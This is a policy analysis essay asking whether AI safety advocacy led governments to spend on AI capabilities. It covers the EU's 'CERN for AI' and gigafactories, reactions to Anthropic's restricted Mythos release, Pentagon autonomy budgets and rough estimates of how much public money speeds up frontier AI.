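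In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament. In the same speech she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models. But she presented the offer as a way to support innovation, and the warning as a reason for rules and international cooperation.

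A more ambitious idea was a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. In her programme for 2024 to 2029, von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way so that Europe could lead in AI innovation.

In *CERN for AI*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed that this new laboratory make trustworthy AI its core mission and try several research approaches at once. They argued that making frontier AI safe and reliable was an unsolved scientific problem that Europe could not leave to foreign companies or to regulation alone.

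They also wanted €30–35 billion over three years to give the laboratory competitive computing. At the time, Europe's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The laboratory would have used its computers to build frontier models, so the plan, like Samuel Hammond's for America, would have funded safety and also put a very large sum into capabilities.

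The same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, gave more detail in early 2025. Its *Building CERN for AI* recommended research into how AI systems work internally and how to make them reliable, followed by larger models based on the most promising results. One independent board would check that the work kept to the laboratory's mission, and another would review decisions to scale up and release models. Member countries would keep final control.

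On 11 February 2025, von der Leyen announced plans to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. She described the partnership behind them as "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). Science|Business noted that the Commission had earlier promised a research council modelled on CERN and now presented the gigafactories as the way to deliver it.

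The shared computing was most of what survived. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published in July by the EU's supercomputing body, describes up to seven centres led by industry. The EU and national governments will be their first big customers, buying computing time for researchers, companies and public bodies to use. There is no core mission to make AI trustworthy, and the two oversight boards are gone. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* lists its aims as industrial strength, productivity, innovation and independence from foreign technology.

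Some of the research agenda survived in the Commission's research programmes, which fund both a network of frontier AI laboratories and projects to make advanced AI safe and secure. But the Commission has not combined these with the gigafactories in a single institution required to put safety first.

It would be wrong to attribute the gigafactories to the think tank. Von der Leyen proposed her research council before Juijn and colleagues published their report, which quoted her proposal. They were trying to steer a plan that politicians already wanted for economic reasons. They may have made the name more popular, but von der Leyen could have proposed a network of data centres under another name.

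Much of the money has also only been promised so far. Public support may reach €10 billion, with another €20 billion expected from private investors, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Most of the public money is due to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028. In November the supercomputing body moved one of its two deadlines to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

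### What the ratios can show

The balance between safety and capability money looks very different depending on where an evaluator starts counting.

| Announcements | Safety | Capability | Capability money per unit of safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March to early November 2023 | £100 million | £1.1 billion | 11 |
| Britain, counting only the summit's increase in computing | £100 million | £200 million | 2 |
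| Canada, computing only | C$50 million | C$2 billion | 40 |
| Canada, with money for adoption | C$50 million | C$2.35 billion | 47 |
| EU gigafactories | No separate sum | Up to €10 billion | Not applicable |

The British figures count the taskforce's first £100 million as safety money, although the taskforce began with other aims. The higher ratio includes £900 million that the government promised before it had planned a summit. The lower ratio excludes that money, so it is closer to what safety advocacy could have caused, but it still depends on the assumption that the computing budget would not have increased without the summit.

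Canada has the most striking ratio of computing to safety spending, but the evidence that safety advocacy caused its computing spending is weak. A high ratio also does not mean that the safety money was a pretext. Testing other people's models costs far less than buying the machines to train new ones, so a government that took both jobs seriously would still spend more on the second. The size of the capability budget shows how much harm is possible if advocates did cause it, but an evaluator needs other evidence to estimate how much of that money would not have been spent without them.

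### Mythos and the case for European models

The restricted release of an AI model in 2026 is more direct evidence that a safety concern can create demand for capabilities. That April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that it threatened computer security around the world. Anthropic gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies instead of releasing the model to the public, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

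Cybersecurity officials in Europe soon told Politico that Europe urgently needed its own hacking technology. One warned of "a significant challenge if we do not start developing our own capabilities" (Gülen, 2026, *Europe urged to build rival AI after Anthropic's Mythos debut*).

When the European Parliament debated the subject on 19 May, politicians of the left and the right called for European AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat who helped write the EU's AI Act, said of Mythos that Europe needed "equivalent firepower". Leïla Chaibi of The Left wanted investment in companies such as Mistral, the French AI developer, before it was too late. According to *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), the liberal Renew group, which had asked for the debate, said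 that Europe had become a "digital colony" and should depend less on foreign AI, cloud services and chips.

Others drew different conclusions from the same model. Markéta Gregorová, a Green, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to Mythos as quickly as possible. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, from a right-wing group, wanted to spend the money on protecting infrastructure and practical exercises. Outside Parliament, CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argued for a secure European facility to test frontier models, which would count as safety spending.

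This is good evidence for the first premise, because politicians named the model when they asked for investment. But Anthropic had warned Europeans about Mythos and also kept most of them from using it. If it had given European governments the model in April, the danger would have been much the same, but the argument for a European rival would have been much weaker. The exclusion seems to have mattered at least as much as the warning. That should worry safety advocates for a different reason. Many of them want companies to restrict access to dangerous models, and a country denied access may respond by supporting another developer.

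Anthropic also sells AI, so its statement about Mythos was an advertisement as well as a warning. A campaign group describing a hypothetical hacking model would probably have had much less effect on the Parliament than a company that had built one.

The argument became stronger on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) treats the order as proof that Washington could ration the technology Europe depends on. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) uses it to argue that Britain can't rely on its allies and needs to build more of its own technology. The order can't explain the debate in May, but it probably explains part of what followed.

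On 7 July the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had faced pressure for a plan since Anthropic launched Mythos, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new Action Plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. Officials accepted that developers may have good safety reasons to limit access, but complained that developers often don't explain how they choose who gets it. They concluded that the EU "must develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities". They did not name Mythos, and they also had American export controls and an older wish for independence to consider.

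To show how quickly AI was improving, the Commission cited research by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete without human help was doubling every few months. The Commission therefore used a safety institute's measurements to help introduce a plan that called for more frontier AI. It also used them to justify better defences and testing, and it could have found similar evidence in the companies' announcements.

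The plan contains far less money than its language suggests. The Commission estimated that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros for its own frontier AI, and that governments could pay only part of it. It listed about €200 million for AI in cybersecurity through the end of the current EU budget, drawn from existing programmes. That is about a thousandth of the cost of frontier AI, even if that cost were only €200 billion. The Commission also promised a new European centre for evaluating AI models in 2027, but did not give its cost.

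To attract larger sums, the Commission was consulting governments on a new public fund that would buy shares in technology companies alongside private investors. The talks had begun on 3 June, after the debate about Mythos but before the American order. The fund would also cover clean energy and biotechnology, so if governments agree to pay for it, an evaluator will need to work out how much goes to frontier AI, and then how much of that is due to Mythos.

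## Whether the money would have come anyway

Companies that sell AI, defence officials who want to use it and politicians who fear China can all ask for capability budgets without help from safety advocates. If they would have got the same money anyway, the counterfactual share of safety advocacy is zero and the second premise fails, even if officials badly misread the warnings. Defence is a good test because Landau-Taylor expects the money to go to military AI, where the other lobbies are strongest.

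### The race story from 2017

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the idea of an AI race with China. Lu summarises the paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In this account, American fears of losing the race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as important as the space race. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman made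 it seven years before the US-China review commission recommended an American AGI Manhattan Project.

Companies later used the story for many purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules.

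Much of this was lobbying against regulation, so it explains light rules better than it explains budgets. But Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the armed forces, also pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than America. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The companies clearly had a motive and lobbied for the money, but none of this shows how much smaller the budget would have been without them. Hashim argued, in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works", but they may also do so because their clients like it.

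Other writers give the government a larger role. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, attribute that framing largely to state actors and policy pundits. A timeline by the AI Now Institute shows government, military and industry bodies building the race story together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes senators of both parties using it in the same hearing in May 2025. Neither companies nor officials needed safety advocates to make them worry about China, so which group was more important hardly matters for the counterfactual share.

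The story of an AI race with China can also increase public spending even if it is inaccurate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Lu notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

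### What safety-minded people added

The same history contains evidence against the safety movement. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to *WIRED*, people who had overlapped at the think tank CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, did much of the groundwork. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

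After ChatGPT came out, the idea spread among American officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Lu thinks that these groups, along with Eric Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project, helped shape the administration's thinking. The technology analyst Paul Triolo goes further in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, saying that people working on AI alignment first popularised the idea of controlling AI by restricting computing hardware. He says they initially wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, but the focus shifted to China in 2021 and 2022.

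Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, and it funds the journalism centre where Lu was a resident. Hashim is Transformer's editor. The article discloses the funding, but readers should still take it into account. Transformer has some reason to blame the companies and little reason to exaggerate its funder's role, so the article's evidence about the foundation is more persuasive than its evidence about the companies.

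This evidence supports the first premise more than the second. People with safety concerns helped convince officials that AGI could decide the balance of power, but the main result was export controls, which need very little public money. The controls might still have increased capability spending in China. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. An evaluator should count any public money Beijing spent on chipmaking in response, as well as any delay the controls caused to Chinese AI, but Lu and Triolo estimate neither.

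Loss of control also seems to have mattered less to Biden's officials than China did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who had spoken to the officials privately and said they were concerned about "ethics, misinformation and job loss" but calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. The reporters' list of concerns doesn't include AI escaping human control.

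Companies and safety advocates are not always easy to tell apart. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a safety mission and Open Philanthropy's support, and Altman was asking intelligence officials for billions of dollars. Dario Amodei warned that year that a race between America and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024, as head of Anthropic, he wanted democracies to scale up AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals.

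The claim that companies would have got the money anyway may rely on companies that the safety movement helped to create. An evaluator who removes only safety lobbying from history, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in place, will find a smaller counterfactual share than one who removes the whole movement. The narrower comparison is right for a donor considering a lobbying grant today, because cancelling the grant would not undo the founding of OpenAI. The wider comparison is right for judging the movement's whole record.

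### Pentagon requests from 2021 to 2027

The Pentagon requested roughly $800 million for AI in fiscal 2021 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024, according to Transformer. Alongside its civil target, the national security commission called in 2021 for $8 billion a year for military AI research, which Transformer describes as a fivefold rise. That implies a starting point of $1.6 billion, twice the Pentagon's request for 2021, so the commission was probably counting work that the Pentagon's AI total left out.

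Later requests look enormous by comparison, partly because they cover different things.

| Fiscal year | Request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2026 | $3.1 billion | Defences against drones |
| 2027 | $74.2 billion | Drones, defences against them and other autonomous systems |
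| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI, by an unofficial count |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", one-off money only |

An official told reporters that fiscal 2026 was the first year in which the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section of the budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. About 90 per cent of the section's $13.4 billion was for vehicles. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. A remotely operated aircraft may have a human pilot and very little AI.

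The money was also spread over 348 budget lines. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, describes an analysis that searched budget documents for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The total from such a search can grow when officials use these terms more often, even if the armed forces buy the same equipment.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, requested $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million. This increase of more than 240 times exaggerates the growth in spending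 on military autonomy, because other offices were already buying drones. The Pentagon also describes the drone money as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with one earlier year is misleading.

Military computing may matter more for frontier AI. The website Defence Blog found a $4.2 billion procurement line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which had received nothing in the previous two years. An unofficial budget analysis, *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, puts the infrastructure at $46 billion and all AI at $58.5 billion. The two infrastructure figures could both be right if most of the money is outside procurement. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy. Subtracting about $54 billion for the drone group leaves enough to cover the $46 billion but doesn't confirm that figure.

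These are all requests, and the largest are the least certain. Most of the drone group's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The administration sought $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. The Senate's spending bill moves nearly $69 billion of that into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

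Whether the Pentagon reached the commission's $8 billion therefore depends on what counts as AI spending. The 2024 request for AI was less than a quarter of that amount, while the 2026 request for autonomy was well above it.

### Who asked for the military money

In 2019, Defence Secretary Mark Esper was urging technology companies to work with the armed forces and warning them about China's ambitions. Palantir, Scale AI and the commission made similar arguments over the next few years. The best-known safety warnings came too late to affect the rise to $1.8 billion. The Pentagon published its fiscal 2024 request in March 2023, shortly before Max Tegmark's pause letter and more than two months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Quieter advocacy could have had an effect earlier, and Matheny sat on the commission, but many other members had ordinary military and commercial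 reasons to want more AI.

In a briefing, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, explained the 2027 request by saying that "drone warfare is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In its budget slides, the Department of War promises to protect American troops from enemy drones and, more generally, to create jobs, but never mentions AI escaping human control. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins its case for higher defence spending with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with technological changes in warfare.

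Officials write budget documents to persuade appropriators, so they may leave out some of their motives. But an official who wanted to use fear of AI to get money would have had good reason to mention that fear. Almost all the drone money would probably have come without safety advocacy. The effect of advocacy on spending for the military's own AI computing is harder to judge. Anyone who asks for tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing presumably expects AI to become very powerful, and could have got that idea from a safety advocate, a company or a chatbot.

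### AI Now's case against the safety groups

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of existential risk played more than a minor part in this. They start with how engineers handle other dangerous systems. Before judging whether a nuclear plant is safe enough, a society has to decide how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. He and his colleagues developed this kind of analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which suggests that rivalry does not justify skipping it.

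No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have filled the gap with tests of a model's general capabilities. These tests don't show whether the model is reliable enough for a particular military task, such as choosing targets. Claims about an arms race and human survival then make ordinary failures seem acceptable for the sake of speed. Their example is a Pentagon task force on language models that evaluated general capabilities and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments.

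The evidence that safety groups caused this is weak. The paper cites four press articles for its claim that "AI safety" proponents are pushing military adoption. One is by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and another reports Amodei's views. A third is about China's plans to build AI for other countries. Only the fourth, by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, has an author who leads a safety nonprofit. Hendrycks did recommend bringing AI into the armed forces, so the claim partly fits him, but he also opposed a crash programme to build superintelligence. None of the four articles shows an official changing a rule or a budget.

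The paper also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance, who said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Khlaaf and Myers West think the vague use of "safety" in AI made safety easier to dismiss. That may be true, but Vance is a poor example of an official persuaded to build AI by talk of existential risk. In an AI Now Institute summary of the paper, Khlaaf herself says that "AI labs and technologists" primarily lead the push for military AI.

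Their argument could still point to a harm that budget totals don't show. If looser testing halves the cost of approving a system, the armed forces can field more AI with the same appropriation. Safety groups that helped loosen the tests would then have sped up military adoption without increasing the budget.

### Estimating the counterfactual share

Nobody can observe what a budget would have been without the advocacy, and two complications make it easy to misjudge.

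Several lobbies may each be enough to win the same budget. If companies alone would have had an 80 per cent chance of winning it and defence officials alone a 70 per cent chance, and these chances are independent, both would have failed only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of the time. Safety advocates who would certainly have succeeded by themselves are then responsible for an expected 6 per cent of the money. In practice the other two lobbies would tend to fail together because they use similar arguments, so the advocates' share could be as high as 20 per cent. Shares calculated this way need not add up to 100 per cent, and a small share for every lobby doesn't mean that lobbying had no effect.

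Advocacy may also bring forward money that would have come later anyway. The Pentagon's AI request rose by about $1 billion between fiscal 2021 and 2024, or roughly $330 million a year. If advocates had brought the whole rise forward by a year, they would account for about 19 per cent of the 2024 request. An evaluator who gave this a 10 per cent chance would put the advocates' expected share at about 2 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, and someone who has interviewed the officials could make a better estimate.

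Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. It can rule out a warning as the cause if the warning came after the decision, as with the 2024 request, but an earlier warning may still have had no effect. An evaluator should also use the date of the decision, not the announcement. For example, the British government had funded its AI Research Resource eight months before the Bletchley summit, which might otherwise seem to have prompted it.

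Documents can show who first proposed a programme and why. Early drafts and internal memos are more useful than speeches, because officials add reasons later to please different audiences. The best evidence would be a draft budget written just before a safety warning, since it would come close to showing what officials would have requested without the warning.

Interviews can fill the gaps, but advocates who need donations have reason to exaggerate their influence, and officials rarely like to admit that a lobbyist changed their minds. Asking an official what the ministry had planned to request before a particular meeting, and checking the answer against the drafts, is better than asking whether the meeting was influential. Rival lobbyists are also worth asking, since they have no reason to credit safety advocates with a budget they wanted themselves.

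Comparing countries helps if they have similar wealth, industries and enemies but fewer safety advocates. China shows that a government can decide to lead the world in AI without treating AGI as the goal. But China is an imperfect comparison for America because each country's spending affects the other's. The American story of an AI race began as a reaction to China's plan.

### What the change of government in 2025 shows

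A change of government can show whether a budget depended on arguments that only the old government accepted. On his first day in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The following month, Vice President JD Vance dismissed worries about safety. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, later called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration started the Genesis Mission and asked for record sums for military autonomy. The drone group is a renamed version of Replicator, a Biden-era programme, according to DroneXL (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the administration's priorities for one-off defence money in fiscal 2027.

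This is strong evidence that a government can want large capability budgets without accepting safety arguments. Krishnan's view counts especially against the second premise. If officials who reject both the danger of AGI and its imminence still want to spend heavily, their support for the spending doesn't depend on advocates convincing them of either.

It doesn't prove that the advocates had no influence. Vance is the kind of official Landau-Taylor's theory predicts, impressed by AI's power and dismissive of its danger. Safety advocates could have helped spread the belief in AI's power years earlier, and that belief could have outlasted the government that first acted on it. To test this, someone would have to find out where the new officials got their ideas. Many of those officials came from technology investment and AI companies, which makes the advocates a less likely source.

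America also fought Iran in 2026, and the total defence request for fiscal 2027 was 42 per cent larger than the previous year's budget. If the $16.5 billion requested for autonomy and drone defences in 2026 had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $23 billion. The actual request was $74 billion, so most of the increase needs an explanation specific to drones, and Hurst offered one unrelated to AI safety.

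The new government's behaviour also doesn't show what Biden would have done without safety advocates. The kind of spending changed as well as the amount. The Trump administration sought deep cuts at the National Science Foundation while requesting far more money for autonomous military systems, so overall support for AI could have stayed steady even if programmes that had depended on safety arguments were lost. An evaluator looking for spending that advocates caused should start with programmes that shrank when the sceptics took over, then check whether the new officials were cutting all similar programmes.

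## What public money does to the pace of AI, and what a faster pace costs

Even if safety advocacy led to some of the public spending on AI capabilities, that money speeds up frontier AI only if it is large enough, or well enough targeted, to change what companies are already doing. The third premise therefore depends first on the amount spent.

### Public and private spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of this is for AI data centres and chips, but it also covers warehouses and ordinary servers. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, up 84 per cent from a year earlier.

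The American government's AI research budget is tiny by comparison. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the White House's request for fiscal 2026 at $2.8 billion across the agencies that report such research, including the Pentagon. The four companies spend that much in about a day and a half. CSIS counted $3.3 billion for civil agencies alone in the previous year, so definitions clearly differ, but under any of them the federal budget is far smaller than the companies' spending. The council describes federal AI research as a complement to industry's investment, and officials aren't trying to match it.

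According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the public share of AI supercomputing power fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The paper counts a machine as public if a government or university owns it, and as mixed if both sectors own it or a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project. The real shift may be larger, because companies are less likely to publish details of their machines.

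Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, found that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. If both rates held for another year, the public share of computing power is now about a tenth.

Newer data on who owns AI chips show the same concentration. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. These figures understate the role of governments, though. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support or arrange, but companies seem to own most of those chips, according to Epoch AI.

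### A four-day estimate

A simple calculation turns these sums into time. In April Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the four companies planned to spend $650 billion this year. Suppose a government adds $5 billion a year to that, and suppose also that:

- all of the $5 billion reaches frontier development;
- a public dollar does as much there as a private dollar;
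- companies spend neither more nor less in response;
- progress depends only on total spending, which doubles every year.

Total spending then reaches each level about four days earlier than it otherwise would (log₂(1 + 5/650) ≈ 0.011 years).

Both private figures have since changed. The midpoint of Fitzgerald's range is $730 billion, and the companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. That is growth of about 78 per cent a year. If a government adds A to existing spending S, and S grows by a factor of g each year, the time gained is ln(1 + A/S) ÷ ln g years. The larger base reduces the gain and the slower growth increases it, so the gain is still about four days.

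Other changes to the inputs matter more. In this table, every row after the second changes one thing in the current figures.

| Assumptions | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.0 days |
| Current figures | 4.3 days |
| Progress follows computing power, which grows fourfold a year | 1.8 days |
| Each public dollar draws in one private dollar | 8.6 days |
| Only a fifth of private spending goes to frontier AI | 21 days |
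| The government adds $29.5 billion | 25 days |
| The government adds $244 billion | 6 months |

The row about frontier AI shows that four days is not a true ceiling. The calculation assumes that all the public money goes to frontier AI, which raises the estimate, but it compares that money with a private total that also pays for a great deal else, which lowers it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic probably had over a million. The big technology companies use much of the rest for their own products or rent it to other customers. The one-fifth in the table is invented, but some correction of this kind is necessary.

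The gain also shrinks over time if the public programme stays the same size. After two more years of 78 per cent growth in private spending, $5 billion a year of public money would advance the frontier by less than a day and a half.

### Where the estimate breaks down

More money doesn't always get companies more computers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply and that some outside suppliers were late, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in April Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion in planned spending to higher component prices. Demand for AI models' output also seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

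When chips are this scarce, a government that buys $5 billion worth mostly takes them from other buyers. If it gives them to universities, it might slow frontier AI development slightly. Over several years, the spending is more likely to speed development up, because large public orders give chipmakers a reason to build factories.

Money could become the scarce input instead. Amazon's free cash flow, roughly what a company has left after running its business and investing, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, according to Chittum. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results. If nervous investors made the companies halve their spending, $5 billion of public money would equal about twice as many days of that spending. A government that became a large customer could also keep projects going that would otherwise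 stop.

Ideas are harder still to fit into the formula. Suppose a university group finds a way to make every training run 5 per cent more efficient. If progress follows computing power, which grows fourfold a year, the method brings progress forward by ln 1.05 ÷ ln 4 years, or about 13 days. On the same basis, $5 billion of extra computing brings it forward by less than two days. The gain from the method lasts only until somebody else would have found it, which could be months. Ideas also come from people with little computing. Chan describes how Chinese companies, short of chips, worked out cheaper ways to build and run models, and how one adopted a technique another had developed.

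Public money trains many of the people who have such ideas, but a doctoral grant takes years to affect a company's models. Governments can also cut this funding while spending more on machines. In April the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 per cent cut in non-defence research, as Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. Such a budget could add a day of computing but leave fewer people to use it.

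Finally, public money may draw in private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. They found that when government-funded research rose by 10 per cent, companies spent 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. Governments tend to fund research in industries that already look promising, where companies might have spent more anyway. To account for this, the economists used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on politics and war than on an industry's prospects.

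Applying that percentage directly to AI would be a mistake, because it comes from much smaller changes in spending, and from research budgets rather than data centres. Adding $5 billion to a federal research budget of $2.8 billion would nearly triple it, and the study's ratio would imply that companies raise their spending by more than two thirds, or about $500 billion. A more cautious assumption is that each public dollar brings in one private dollar, which gives just under nine days. European officials hope for two private euros per public euro in the gigafactories, but companies might have spent some of that money on computing anyway.

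### How fast a national project could go

The calculation fails if a government takes over the computers companies already have. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run such a project could support. It assumes that the American government would pool private computing and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That would be about $122 billion a year to match the Manhattan Project, or $244 billion to match Apollo.

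They calculated that with $244 billion a year for three years, the project could train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. A second method, which added up the chips American companies were likely to buy, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend.

They did not expect a lack of electricity to prevent this. The project would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, which would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. But energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

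Pooling accounts for about one of the two years. It would multiply the computing available to the largest project by four or five, an increase that takes about a year on the trend. Since pooling needs little new money, an evaluator who looked only at the budget would miss about half of the effect.

The part that depends on money looks out of date. Four companies now spend three times the Apollo-sized budget by themselves, so the same public money would add only about six months by the formula. Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out several obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a buyer this large would push up prices, and researchers have to do smaller test runs before a very large one. A bigger training run also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because a project that used most of the country's chips for one model would leave fewer for experiments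 and for the products that bring in companies' revenue.

### Which budgets matter most

The five main kinds of public spending differ in how directly they reach the frontier. A rough ranking by effect per dollar, from weakest to strongest, would be:

1. Military adoption. The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for autonomy, drones and logistics pays mostly for equipment, and drones don't need frontier models.
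2. AI for science. Programmes such as the Genesis Mission could eventually help AI research, but that is not their main purpose.
3. Academic computing. The machines are small by industry standards, but they train AI researchers and sometimes produce methods that companies adopt.
4. Industry support. Subsidised data centres, guaranteed purchases and help with electricity go to firms that may be building frontier models, and to the things those firms lack.
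5. A national AGI project. Its purpose is to advance the frontier, and pooling could speed it up by more than the budget alone would.

The order of the middle three is uncertain, and military computing doesn't fit the ranking well. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. If the armed forces spent it all in a year on frontier development, it would equal about 25 days of the companies' spending at the 2026 level, or two weeks if that spending grows by another 78 per cent in 2027. The real figure is probably far lower, because the Pentagon is mostly adopting commercial models for tasks such as battle management and logistics. But a government that owns the machines could later train its own models on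 them without a new appropriation for chips.

Apart from that request, the budgets that safety advocates could plausibly have influenced so far are mostly for academic computing and AI for science. These are likely to advance the frontier by days at most. The third premise is much stronger for a national AGI project, which no government has yet funded.

### Whether lost time raises the risk

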